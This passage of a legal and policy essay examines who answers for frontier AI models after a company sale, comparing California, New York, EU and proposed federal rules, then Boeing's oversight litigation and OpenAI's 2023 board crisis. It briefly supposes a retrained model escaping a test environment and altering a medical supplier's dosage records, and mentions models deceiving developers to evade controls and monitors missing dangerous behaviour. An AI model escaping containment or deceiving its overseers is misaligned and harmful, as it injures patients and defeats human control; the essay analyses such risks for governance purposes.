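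An outside enforcer would have helped more. The founders could have given a trust or charity the right to sue, or a special share with a veto over changes to the safety terms. Public officials can also enforce such terms, as two state attorneys general do for OpenAI's safety commitments. Google might have refused to buy on these conditions, but the founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, when Facebook was also interested in DeepMind and Google did not yet own the company's code.

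After the sale, the founders' main leverage over Google was that they could quit. This leverage was strong in 2014, when few people could do their work, and it may explain why DeepMind kept its autonomy for as long as it did. It weakened as Google trained other researchers and came to own everything DeepMind had built. Suleyman left Google in 2022, and DeepMind carried on without him. More recent departures have done Google more harm. In one week of June 2026, it lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, whom it had rehired through the Character.AI deal, to OpenAI. But people who leave one at a time, often for better pay, put little pressure on a company to keep a particular safety promise.

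The agreement described in the 1843 article was meant for the arrival of AGI. In an August 2026 message to staff, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory and said he felt AGI was "close at hand". Neither he nor Google has said publicly whether the agreement is still in force.

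## Laws that decide who answers for a model after it is sold

DeepMind's founders had only a private contract to hold Google to its promises. A statute can bind a buyer that promised nothing, but it has to specify which company is responsible, and after a sale the company that trained a model may not be the one running it. Most AI laws put their duties on a "developer". MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that small differences in how states define this word can determine whether a law covers a handful of frontier laboratories or nearly any business that modifies an AI system.

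The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would attach duties to companies rather than models, for example once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. This would work well when the buyer is a large laboratory, because the rules would already cover it. A business that bought one dangerous model and did no research of its own might spend too little to be covered. Current American laws mostly place duties on whoever trained the model.

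### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's definitions, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, define a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definitions contain no rule for someone who later buys such a model.

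Mergers and share purchases cause little difficulty, because the company that trained the model either still exists or has presumably passed its duties to the surviving company. Asset purchases are harder, because the seller is still a company that "has trained" a frontier model, while the buyer has only bought one.

The buyer could become a frontier developer by training the model further, but how much training that takes is unclear. A frontier developer must have "used", or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. The statute also adds the original training run to any later modifications, so a regulator could argue that even light retraining makes the buyer a developer. Counting only the buyer's own training seems closer to the statute's wording, since the buyer did not use the computing power for the original run.

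A frontier developer counts as "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controller. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue would become large if a company with $5 billion in revenue bought its shares. Elon Musk's companies would have counted together even before SpaceX bought xAI. The parent's revenue counts toward the threshold, but the duties stay with the subsidiary that trained the model.

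California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. This does little to control where the weights go in a sale, because a sale approved by the board is an authorised transfer. Developers must also post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Selling an unreleased model arguably triggers this requirement, although the law exempts handing a model over mainly for development or evaluation.

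According to the National Law Review, frontier developers must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they involve death or serious injury. The duty covers a developer's own models, so a seller could argue that it does not apply to a model it has sold. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving "the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception category would not literally cover deceiving a buyer that is not a frontier developer.

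The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions. The instructions it quotes are to keep the law aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier", a description that does not obviously include a company that only buys a model.

### New York's missing buyer clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered sales. Under the version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a model and kept none, the recipient would "be considered the large developer" and take on the law's duties. This would have settled who answers for a model after a clean asset sale, but not after a licence-and-hire deal, in which the start-up keeps its rights.

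Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. CounselStack marks the old text as effective from 19 March, so the buyer clause seems to have been formally in effect for about a week. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the buyer clause and matches California's definition of a frontier developer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

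Only a disclosure rule remains. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new state office and renew it every two years, after any material change, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the previous five years. If the parent is listed on a stock exchange, the statement must name only owners of 50% or more. Musk might not appear in the statement, because he has most of SpaceX's votes but less than half of its shares.

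The legislature did not specify whether the seller or the buyer must renew the statement. Large frontier developers must file, but a buyer might not be one. The fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement applies to "any person", but only where the law required a statement. The new office can adopt rules and could use them to clarify who must renew.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing statement, which let a developer reporting on a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" describe the limits of its knowledge. She apparently expected the original developer to keep reporting after someone else had changed the model. The amended act does not contain that wording.

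Only the attorney general can enforce the act's safety duties in court, and only against large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that sells its main product may drop below $500 million in revenue the following year. It would then still have to report incidents, but would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

### SB 1047 and structures built to avoid liability

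In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies, in setting up their structure, took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate efforts to recover penalties or damages or obtain a court order.

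The clause went beyond ordinary veil piercing because it required neither fraud nor mixed-up finances, and a judge who found both conditions met would have had to apply it. It is less certain to have covered company purchases, because a court might well have called an ordinary triangular merger purposeful but reasonable. The second condition would also have been hard to meet for a subsidiary as valuable as xAI, which could pay most judgments itself. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, so injured people would have depended on the state to use the clause.

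The first version of New York's RAISE bill, which the state legislature printed in March 2025, copied the corporate-structure clause almost word for word and also contained the buyer clause. The corporate-structure clause was gone by June 2025 and the buyer clause by March 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) puts most duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 25 explicitly transfers that role for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but must normally give the new one the information and technical access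 it needs. Of all these laws, this one comes closest to placing responsibility on whoever controls the system now.

Article 25 does not cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines fill part of the gap by treating a company that modifies such a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. No equivalent rule covers a company that buys a model and runs it unchanged. The buyer neither developed the model nor had it developed, so the seller may remain the provider of a model it can no longer switch off.

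The thresholds differ a good deal. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a buyer becomes responsible through retraining at these points:

| Law | Retraining needed | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, narrow reading | 10^26 operations | 50% |
| EU AI Act guidelines | About 6.7 × 10^25 | 33% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million | 15% |

Removing a model's safety training can take far less computing power than any of these thresholds, so a buyer could make a model much more dangerous without reaching one.

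### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024) determines who must compensate people injured by defective products. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It lists software as a product, so Character.AI could not defeat a European claim by arguing, as it did in Florida, that its app was a service. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data.

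A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A company that sells its model but keeps patching it for the buyer can therefore still be liable for defects that appear after the sale.

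The directive treats a buyer that markets the product under its own name as a manufacturer. The same applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market. The directive sets no computing threshold for substantial modification. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. That would be difficult with a retrained model, because retraining can change weights throughout the model.

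When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them, and no contract can take that right away. The directive has no special rule for a company that sells its assets and dissolves. It only allows member states to use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims whose defendants are insolvent or no longer exist.

### Liability proposals in Congress

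The United States has no comparable federal law. In November 2026, two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and leaves states free to go further. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This clause would help people harmed by a model that escapes its limits, but how much it helped after a sale would depend on whether "developer" includes the buyer. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, used the familiar definition of a developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated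 the training of" a frontier model, in a July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A buyer that runs an agent would presumably be liable as its operator, even if another company trained it. Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety too, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

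The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a state bill that would make the frontier developer the manufacturer of its model "except where a third party has substantially altered the model" and allow joint liability along the chain of companies involved. Another of its draft bills would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. Read literally, this might void a seller's ordinary promise to reimburse a buyer if the buyer is itself a frontier developer. The provision was probably written with customers in mind, and a state that adopts it should say so in the text.

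### Buyers who discover a target's misconduct

Under a 2023 policy, the Justice Department spares buyers who promptly report crimes by the company they bought. The purchase must be a genuine arm's-length deal, and the policy does not cover misconduct that was already public or that the company had to disclose anyway.

SpaceX probably could not have used the policy for anything it found at xAI, because Musk controlled both sides of the sale. GM could not have used it for Cruise's false accident report, because Cruise filed the report seven years after GM bought the company. Mandatory incident reporting may also narrow the policy's use for AI, if prosecutors decide that a disclosure is not voluntary when the company already had to report to a state agency.

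The policy covers only crimes, so it could not have helped Nightwing with the $8.4 million civil settlement over the business it bought from Raytheon. The settlement concerned a computer system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021, and it named Nightwing as successor to a Raytheon subsidiary's liability. A former Raytheon engineering director had brought the case as a whistleblower and received about $1.5 million. An AI laboratory that exaggerates its security to a federal customer could leave whoever buys the laboratory with the same kind of claim.

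### Records for later claims

Someone injured after a sale needs evidence of how the seller tested the model and what the seller knew. SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended RAISE Act only requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability draft would give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, so even the longer retention period could end before the deadline to sue.

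Incident reports are of limited help to claimants because California and New York exempt them from public records requests. A claimant would have to sue and then ask a court for the documents. Under the European directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and will presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. That gives companies a reason to keep good records, but after an asset sale one company may hold the test results and another the model. None of the American texts requires the seller to pass its safety records to the buyer, so a buyer should demand them in the purchase contract.

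### A worked timeline

Company A has $200 million in annual revenue. It spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and releases it in California, New York and the EU in March 2027. In September it sells every right in the model to company B for cash. B has $3 billion in revenue but has never trained a frontier model. In November B retrains the model to refuse fewer requests, using 10^25 operations, a twentieth of the original amount. B then offers the model under B's name. In January 2028 the model escapes a test environment on B's servers, breaks into a medical supplier's computers and alters dosage records. Patients in New York and Germany are injured.

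| Law or bill | Who must report | Who may be sued or fined | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A, if the model still counts as A's | Probably nobody | Whether B's retraining makes it a developer |
| RAISE, amended | A, on the same condition, within 72 hours | Probably nobody | Who updates the ownership statement after a sale |
| RAISE, 2025 text (replaced) | B, within 72 hours | B, by the attorney general | Whether A keeps any duty for the model |
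| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably nobody, since A no longer controls the altered copy | A, by the attorney general, if it took too little care before release | Any duty on a buyer that retrains lightly |
| EU AI Act | A for the model; B if its system is high-risk | Whichever company is the provider, by regulators | Whether A is still the provider after the sale |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody | B, and A for defects present at the sale, by the German patient | Whether model files alone are a product |
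| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | The developer, by injured third parties | Whether B is a developer |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Not its main subject | A and B | How to divide the loss between them |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act handle this case worst. A may have to report an accident on another company's servers that it may know nothing about, while B has the facts but probably no duty to report them. A is too small to face the penalties, and B, though large enough, is not a frontier developer on the narrow reading. Only large developers file ownership statements, so A had none to update in September, and New York's new office might never have heard of the sale.

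The New York patient can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which the RAISE Act does not change. B is the obvious defendant because it weakened the model's refusals and was running the model when it escaped. A would point to B's changes, and B might answer that the model could already break out of a test environment when A sold it. A's test records could help settle that dispute, if A has kept them.

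If B had bought A's shares instead, A would have remained the developer, and B's revenue would have made A a large developer. A would have had to report the incident or face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state, and in New York it would also have had to file a statement identifying B as its owner. But if A's own staff had done the retraining, limited liability might have limited the patients to claims against A.

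## Boeing: how courts judge a board's oversight of safety

Statutes such as California's SB 53 put duties on companies, while Delaware's oversight duty applies to directors personally, and shareholders can enforce it after a disaster through a derivative suit. The litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice and killed 346 people, produced the fullest court account of a board that failed to oversee safety-critical software. The case didn't arise from the sale of a company, but the shareholders who sued traced Boeing's neglect of engineering partly to its 1997 purchase of McDonnell Douglas, whose former leaders later ran the combined company.

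### From Caremark to Marchand

The duty is named after the 1996 Caremark case, in which the Court of Chancery called a claim for failing to monitor a company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Delaware's supreme court confirmed the duty ten years later in Stone v. Ritter, as Morgan Zurn, the judge in the Boeing case, recounts in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Under Stone, directors breach the duty if they have "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they have set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

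Both branches require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Gross negligence is not enough, and a disaster does not by itself prove bad faith. Most claims fail on this requirement, because directors seldom write down that they are ignoring a risk. Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to sue. To take over the claim, shareholders must give specific reasons why the board cannot judge it impartially, usually that a majority of directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must do this before they can question any witnesses.

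Delaware's supreme court made the first branch easier to use in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) by letting shareholders show bad faith without an admission from directors. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had suffered a listeria outbreak that killed three people and, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), brought the company close to bankruptcy. Its managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought the oversight duty would be a "chimera" if such discretionary reporting were enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". The court inferred bad faith because the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for considering it, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no sign in its minutes of regular discussion.

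### The software and the two crashes

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an existing aircraft might affect safety. Judge Zurn took her account of these events from the shareholders' complaint and Boeing's own documents, and at that stage of the case she had to accept the allegations as true.

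The new engines tended to tilt the aircraft's nose upward. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and weather or birds could easily disable that type of sensor. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also activate at low speed on the sensor's signal alone, but did not update the safety assessment it had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would need only four. Its pilot manuals contained no substantive description of MCAS.

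On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its MCAS software repeatedly forced the nose down, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction to the software, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again repeatedly forced the nose down, killing 157 people.

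### What reached the directors

None of the board's five committees had a charter that mentioned airplane safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Engineers could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but no warning of this kind reached the directors.

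Most of what the directors heard came from Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman of the board. He first wrote to them about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, in a half-page email. He said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the system. Muilenburg told the directors the claim was "categorically false" and blamed the crew.

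The board's first call about the crash took place on 23 November. Attendance was optional and nobody kept minutes, but management's talking points explained MCAS and a planned software change, so directors who joined may have learned more than they had from the emails. At the December meeting, the crash came up mainly in a five-minute slot for a legal memo. In February 2019, 13 days before the second crash, the board decided to delay any investigation of its own, probably until regulators had finished theirs.

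The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March. The board did not examine MCAS critically until April, when it also set up a committee on airplane safety and first heard from the heads of engineering and safety in Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

### The 2021 ruling and the settlement

In September 2021 Zurn let the shareholders' claims against the directors proceed on both branches. On the first branch, the facts closely resembled those in Marchand. The directors argued that they had tracked the FAA's certification of the aircraft and visited Boeing's factories. Zurn found that they had tracked certification because it affected schedules and revenue, and that satisfying a regulator does not show that a board is monitoring safety. On the second branch, she held that the Lion Air crash was a red flag and that the directors had accepted management's assurances without testing them.

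Zurn also found direct evidence of bad faith. Five days after the second crash, a director, Arthur Collins, sent an email proposing that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. He reminded the lead director, David Calhoun, that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where both had been directors, had begun with product safety. Calhoun later told newspapers, falsely, that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash, and Zurn concluded that he knew what the board should have done. Collins's email seems weaker evidence than she suggests, because a director who proposes a reform after a disaster is not necessarily admitting earlier bad faith. Treating such emails as admissions could also discourage directors from writing them. The Medtronic comparison is more damaging because it shows that two directors already knew of a better practice.

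The directors stressed in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only a partial record. Zurn later said she had found that the directors were substantially likely to be liable, not that they had breached their duties. The parties agreed to settle within a month of the ruling, so the question never went to trial.

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). That was about 1% of the $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated in 2020 the crashes had cost it. Boeing also agreed to these changes:

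- at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety
- a bylaw separating the posts of chairman and chief executive
- a safety committee made up only of independent directors
- reports from the chief aerospace safety officer to the full board at least twice a year
- a neutral ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf
- consideration of safety measures when setting executives' pay

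The ombudsperson programme had to last five years and the other terms at least four. One shareholder objected that the directors should pay something themselves. Zurn replied that no court had held them liable, and that winning at trial would not have produced the governance changes. The plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that proving the directors liable for failings before the first crash would have been very difficult, but he thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger.

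### Muilenburg's dismissal

Muilenburg was a career Boeing executive without a founder's voting power, so the board could have dismissed him at any time. It waited more than nine months after the second crash. Kyle Vogt, by contrast, left Cruise within a month of its suspension.

In March 2019 one director praised Muilenburg's "strong leadership", and Collins wrote that the board had not lost confidence in management. In October the board made Calhoun chairman, and in early November he still said that "Dennis has done everything right". On 22 December, after the FAA had reprimanded Muilenburg and the New York Times had reported on his failings, the directors voted to dismiss him and make Calhoun chief executive. They said they wanted to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators, customers and shareholders. As at Cruise, the chief executive seems to have lost his job more because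 regulators no longer trusted the company than because the board had judged his handling of safety. Calhoun later admitted that the board had never seriously questioned Muilenburg's strategy, partly because the company had been doing so well.

The board did not dismiss Muilenburg for cause and publicly called his departure a resignation, then a retirement. He kept unvested share awards worth about $38.6 million. At the settlement hearing, a lawyer for the objecting shareholder put his total package at $62 million. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors had bought his silence about their own failings, but Zurn dismissed this claim for lack of specific facts. In her view, avoiding a damaging public dispute was a legitimate business reason to let him keep the awards.

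### Officers' duties and the second Boeing case

Boeing's lawyers had also argued that officers, unlike directors, owe no oversight duty. Zurn did not need to decide this in 2021, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to sue the officers itself. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery settled the question in a 2023 case about McDonald's, when it extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility. An AI developer's head of security would therefore owe a duty to oversee security, and its chief executive would owe a much broader one. But shareholders can enforce this duty only if the board is too compromised to decide whether to sue, so they pose little legal risk to an officer under a well-run board.

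A second Boeing case illustrates this. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued ten directors and thirteen officers, but by then the board worked very differently.

| What the court examined | After the 2018 crash | After the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
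| Committee for airplane safety | None | Met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Safety on the board's agenda | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
| Source of safety information | Mostly the chief executive, at his discretion | Standing reports on incidents, risks and employees' concerns |
| First meeting about the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |

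Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, of the directors' law firm, note that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again. Because the claims against the directors failed, the board could decide for itself whether to sue the officers, so the shareholders' claims against the officers failed too.

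The shareholders had filled 95 pages with supposed red flags from the board's own reports. Many concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, rather than breaches of the law, and others were unrelated to the missing bolts. The board had also agreed to slow production to protect quality, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Zurn reasoned persuasively that if every report of a problem counted against directors, those who asked for more information would run a greater risk than those who asked for none.

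The factory still had problems despite these reports. In 2023 management told the board that its efforts to stop employees from wrongly certifying work as complete had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Federal accident investigators later blamed the blowout on "systemic nonconformance issues". The directors had still met their oversight duty, which requires them to try in good faith.

### Questions for an AI developer's board

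According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, so predictions about such claims rest on analogy to other cases. Oversight claims of any kind rarely reach trial. An article by Yehonatan Shiman on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog suggests that the claim against Meta's directors and officers, which reached trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so.

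A court would probably ask first whether the neglected risk was central to the business and whether the law regulated it. A company whose main business is selling frontier models could hardly deny that containment is mission critical. It would be harder to show that the law regulated containment. After hackers attacked customers of the software company SolarWinds, the Court of Chancery treated cybersecurity as a business risk and dismissed the shareholders' suit. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the company directors' association NACD, explains that failing to oversee such a risk is actionable only if it violates positive law, meaning binding legal rules.

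Until recently, that distinction would have protected most AI boards. SB 53 has changed that. Its risk-management duty extends to a developer's internal use of its models, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains. Directors who knew that their company was ignoring this duty would be overlooking illegality, not taking a business risk. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* would also allow claims where a company depends heavily on a technology and non-binding industry rules call for action. It cites the SolarWinds case, but the shareholders lost, so voluntary standards probably create less legal risk for a board than the centre suggests.

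A court would then look at how information reaches the directors. The Boeing rulings suggest asking:

- Does a committee's charter assign it model safety, as at OpenAI?
- Must managers report test failures and containment incidents on a fixed schedule, or does the chief executive choose what to pass on?
- Can a safety researcher's warning reach a director without the chief executive's approval?
- After a serious incident, did the directors order an investigation and consider withdrawing the model, and do the minutes show it?

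*Does AI Care About Caremark?*, an article by the law firm Akin, warns that a patchwork of operating-level checks will not satisfy a board's duty of oversight. It adds that company law gives directors a baseline in areas such as auditing, where rules prescribe committees and charters, but that AI regulation is fragmented. Boards overseeing AI must therefore design more of the oversight system themselves.

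Matera (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that the oversight duty has always been structured around information, and that companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. This matters especially to a developer that uses one model to watch another, because the board will receive reassuring reports if the monitor misses dangerous behaviour. Directors should therefore ask how often the monitor fails and who checks it. Honest reliance on a flawed monitor would probably not be bad faith, but continuing to rely on it after learning that it fails might be.

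### Whether the duty protects the public

Zurn began her 2021 opinion by calling the dead and their families the "primary victims" of the crashes. She then wrote that company law recognises another set of victims, Boeing and its shareholders. The $237.5 million went to Boeing. The families had to rely on their own claims and on Boeing's agreements with federal prosecutors, which provided a $500 million fund in 2021 and another $444.5 million in 2025.

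Another problem is that courts measure damages in a derivative suit by the company's losses, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. Where limited liability shields a parent company from that cost, its shareholders may have little to recover. Some shareholders cannot sue at all, such as those who fall below SpaceX's 3% ownership threshold in Texas.

Defenders of the duty can answer that its main value comes before any lawsuit. In her 2026 opinion, Zurn called it "a prod" towards greater care. Shareholders can demand a company's records before suing, and at Boeing they obtained more than 44,100 documents. Zurn inferred that any evidence in the directors' favour missing from those documents did not exist. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders. Directors can create such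 a record honestly only if they put safety on the agenda and respond to what they hear.

Boeing's experience supports this answer only in part. Its board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019, three months before shareholders filed the derivative complaint that alleged the board was too compromised to sue. The grounding of the fleet and the scrutiny that followed probably did more to prompt this than fear of an oversight claim, although the settlement later strengthened the committee. In 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the blowout, before the safety committee had met.

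## OpenAI in 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been candid with them. They discussed a merger that weekend, but nobody bought the company, and four days after the dismissal they agreed to take him back. No accident had prompted the dismissal, whereas Boeing's directors had kept their chief executive for nine months after a second fatal crash. Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, accused its leaders of betraying its non-profit purpose. Former directors and executives testified about the dismissal before a jury in 2026.

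### A board that answered to no shareholders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and staff, and the non-profit's board governed both. According to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article on the structure, investors could at first earn no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

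A non-profit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote out OpenAI's directors. The directors chose new members themselves. They could also remove one another, which directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. Altman was a co-founder, but he had no super-voting shares to replace the board with.

| Director | Main job | Equity in OpenAI | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None held directly | No |
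| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and board chairman | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | None | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | None | Yes |

In its dismissal notice, OpenAI (2023) described most of the board as independent. Three of the four remaining directors were, but the original board had six members, so the independent directors had needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several other directors left the board.

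According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), the four directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the change the next day. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to keep working for the company, and he resigned in protest.

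### The evidence against Altman

After Sutskever raised his concerns, the independent directors asked him for supporting material. He wrote them a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he feared that Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. It also gave her account, which she had heard from another executive, of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Sutskever did not check the story with that executive or interview several other people the memo named, and he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He said in his deposition that he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

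Sutskever had reasons to protect OpenAI when he testified. By the trial his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests make his criticism of Altman more credible and his criticism of the board's process perhaps a little less credible.

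Murati had dealt with Altman directly, and in a September 2022 memo to him she complained of "constant panic" over projects and goals. The Standard reported that when she was asked in her deposition whether she had thought Altman honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always". She also testified that he had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the deployment safety board, an internal review body, to examine a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same dispute, over GPT-4 Turbo, but he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

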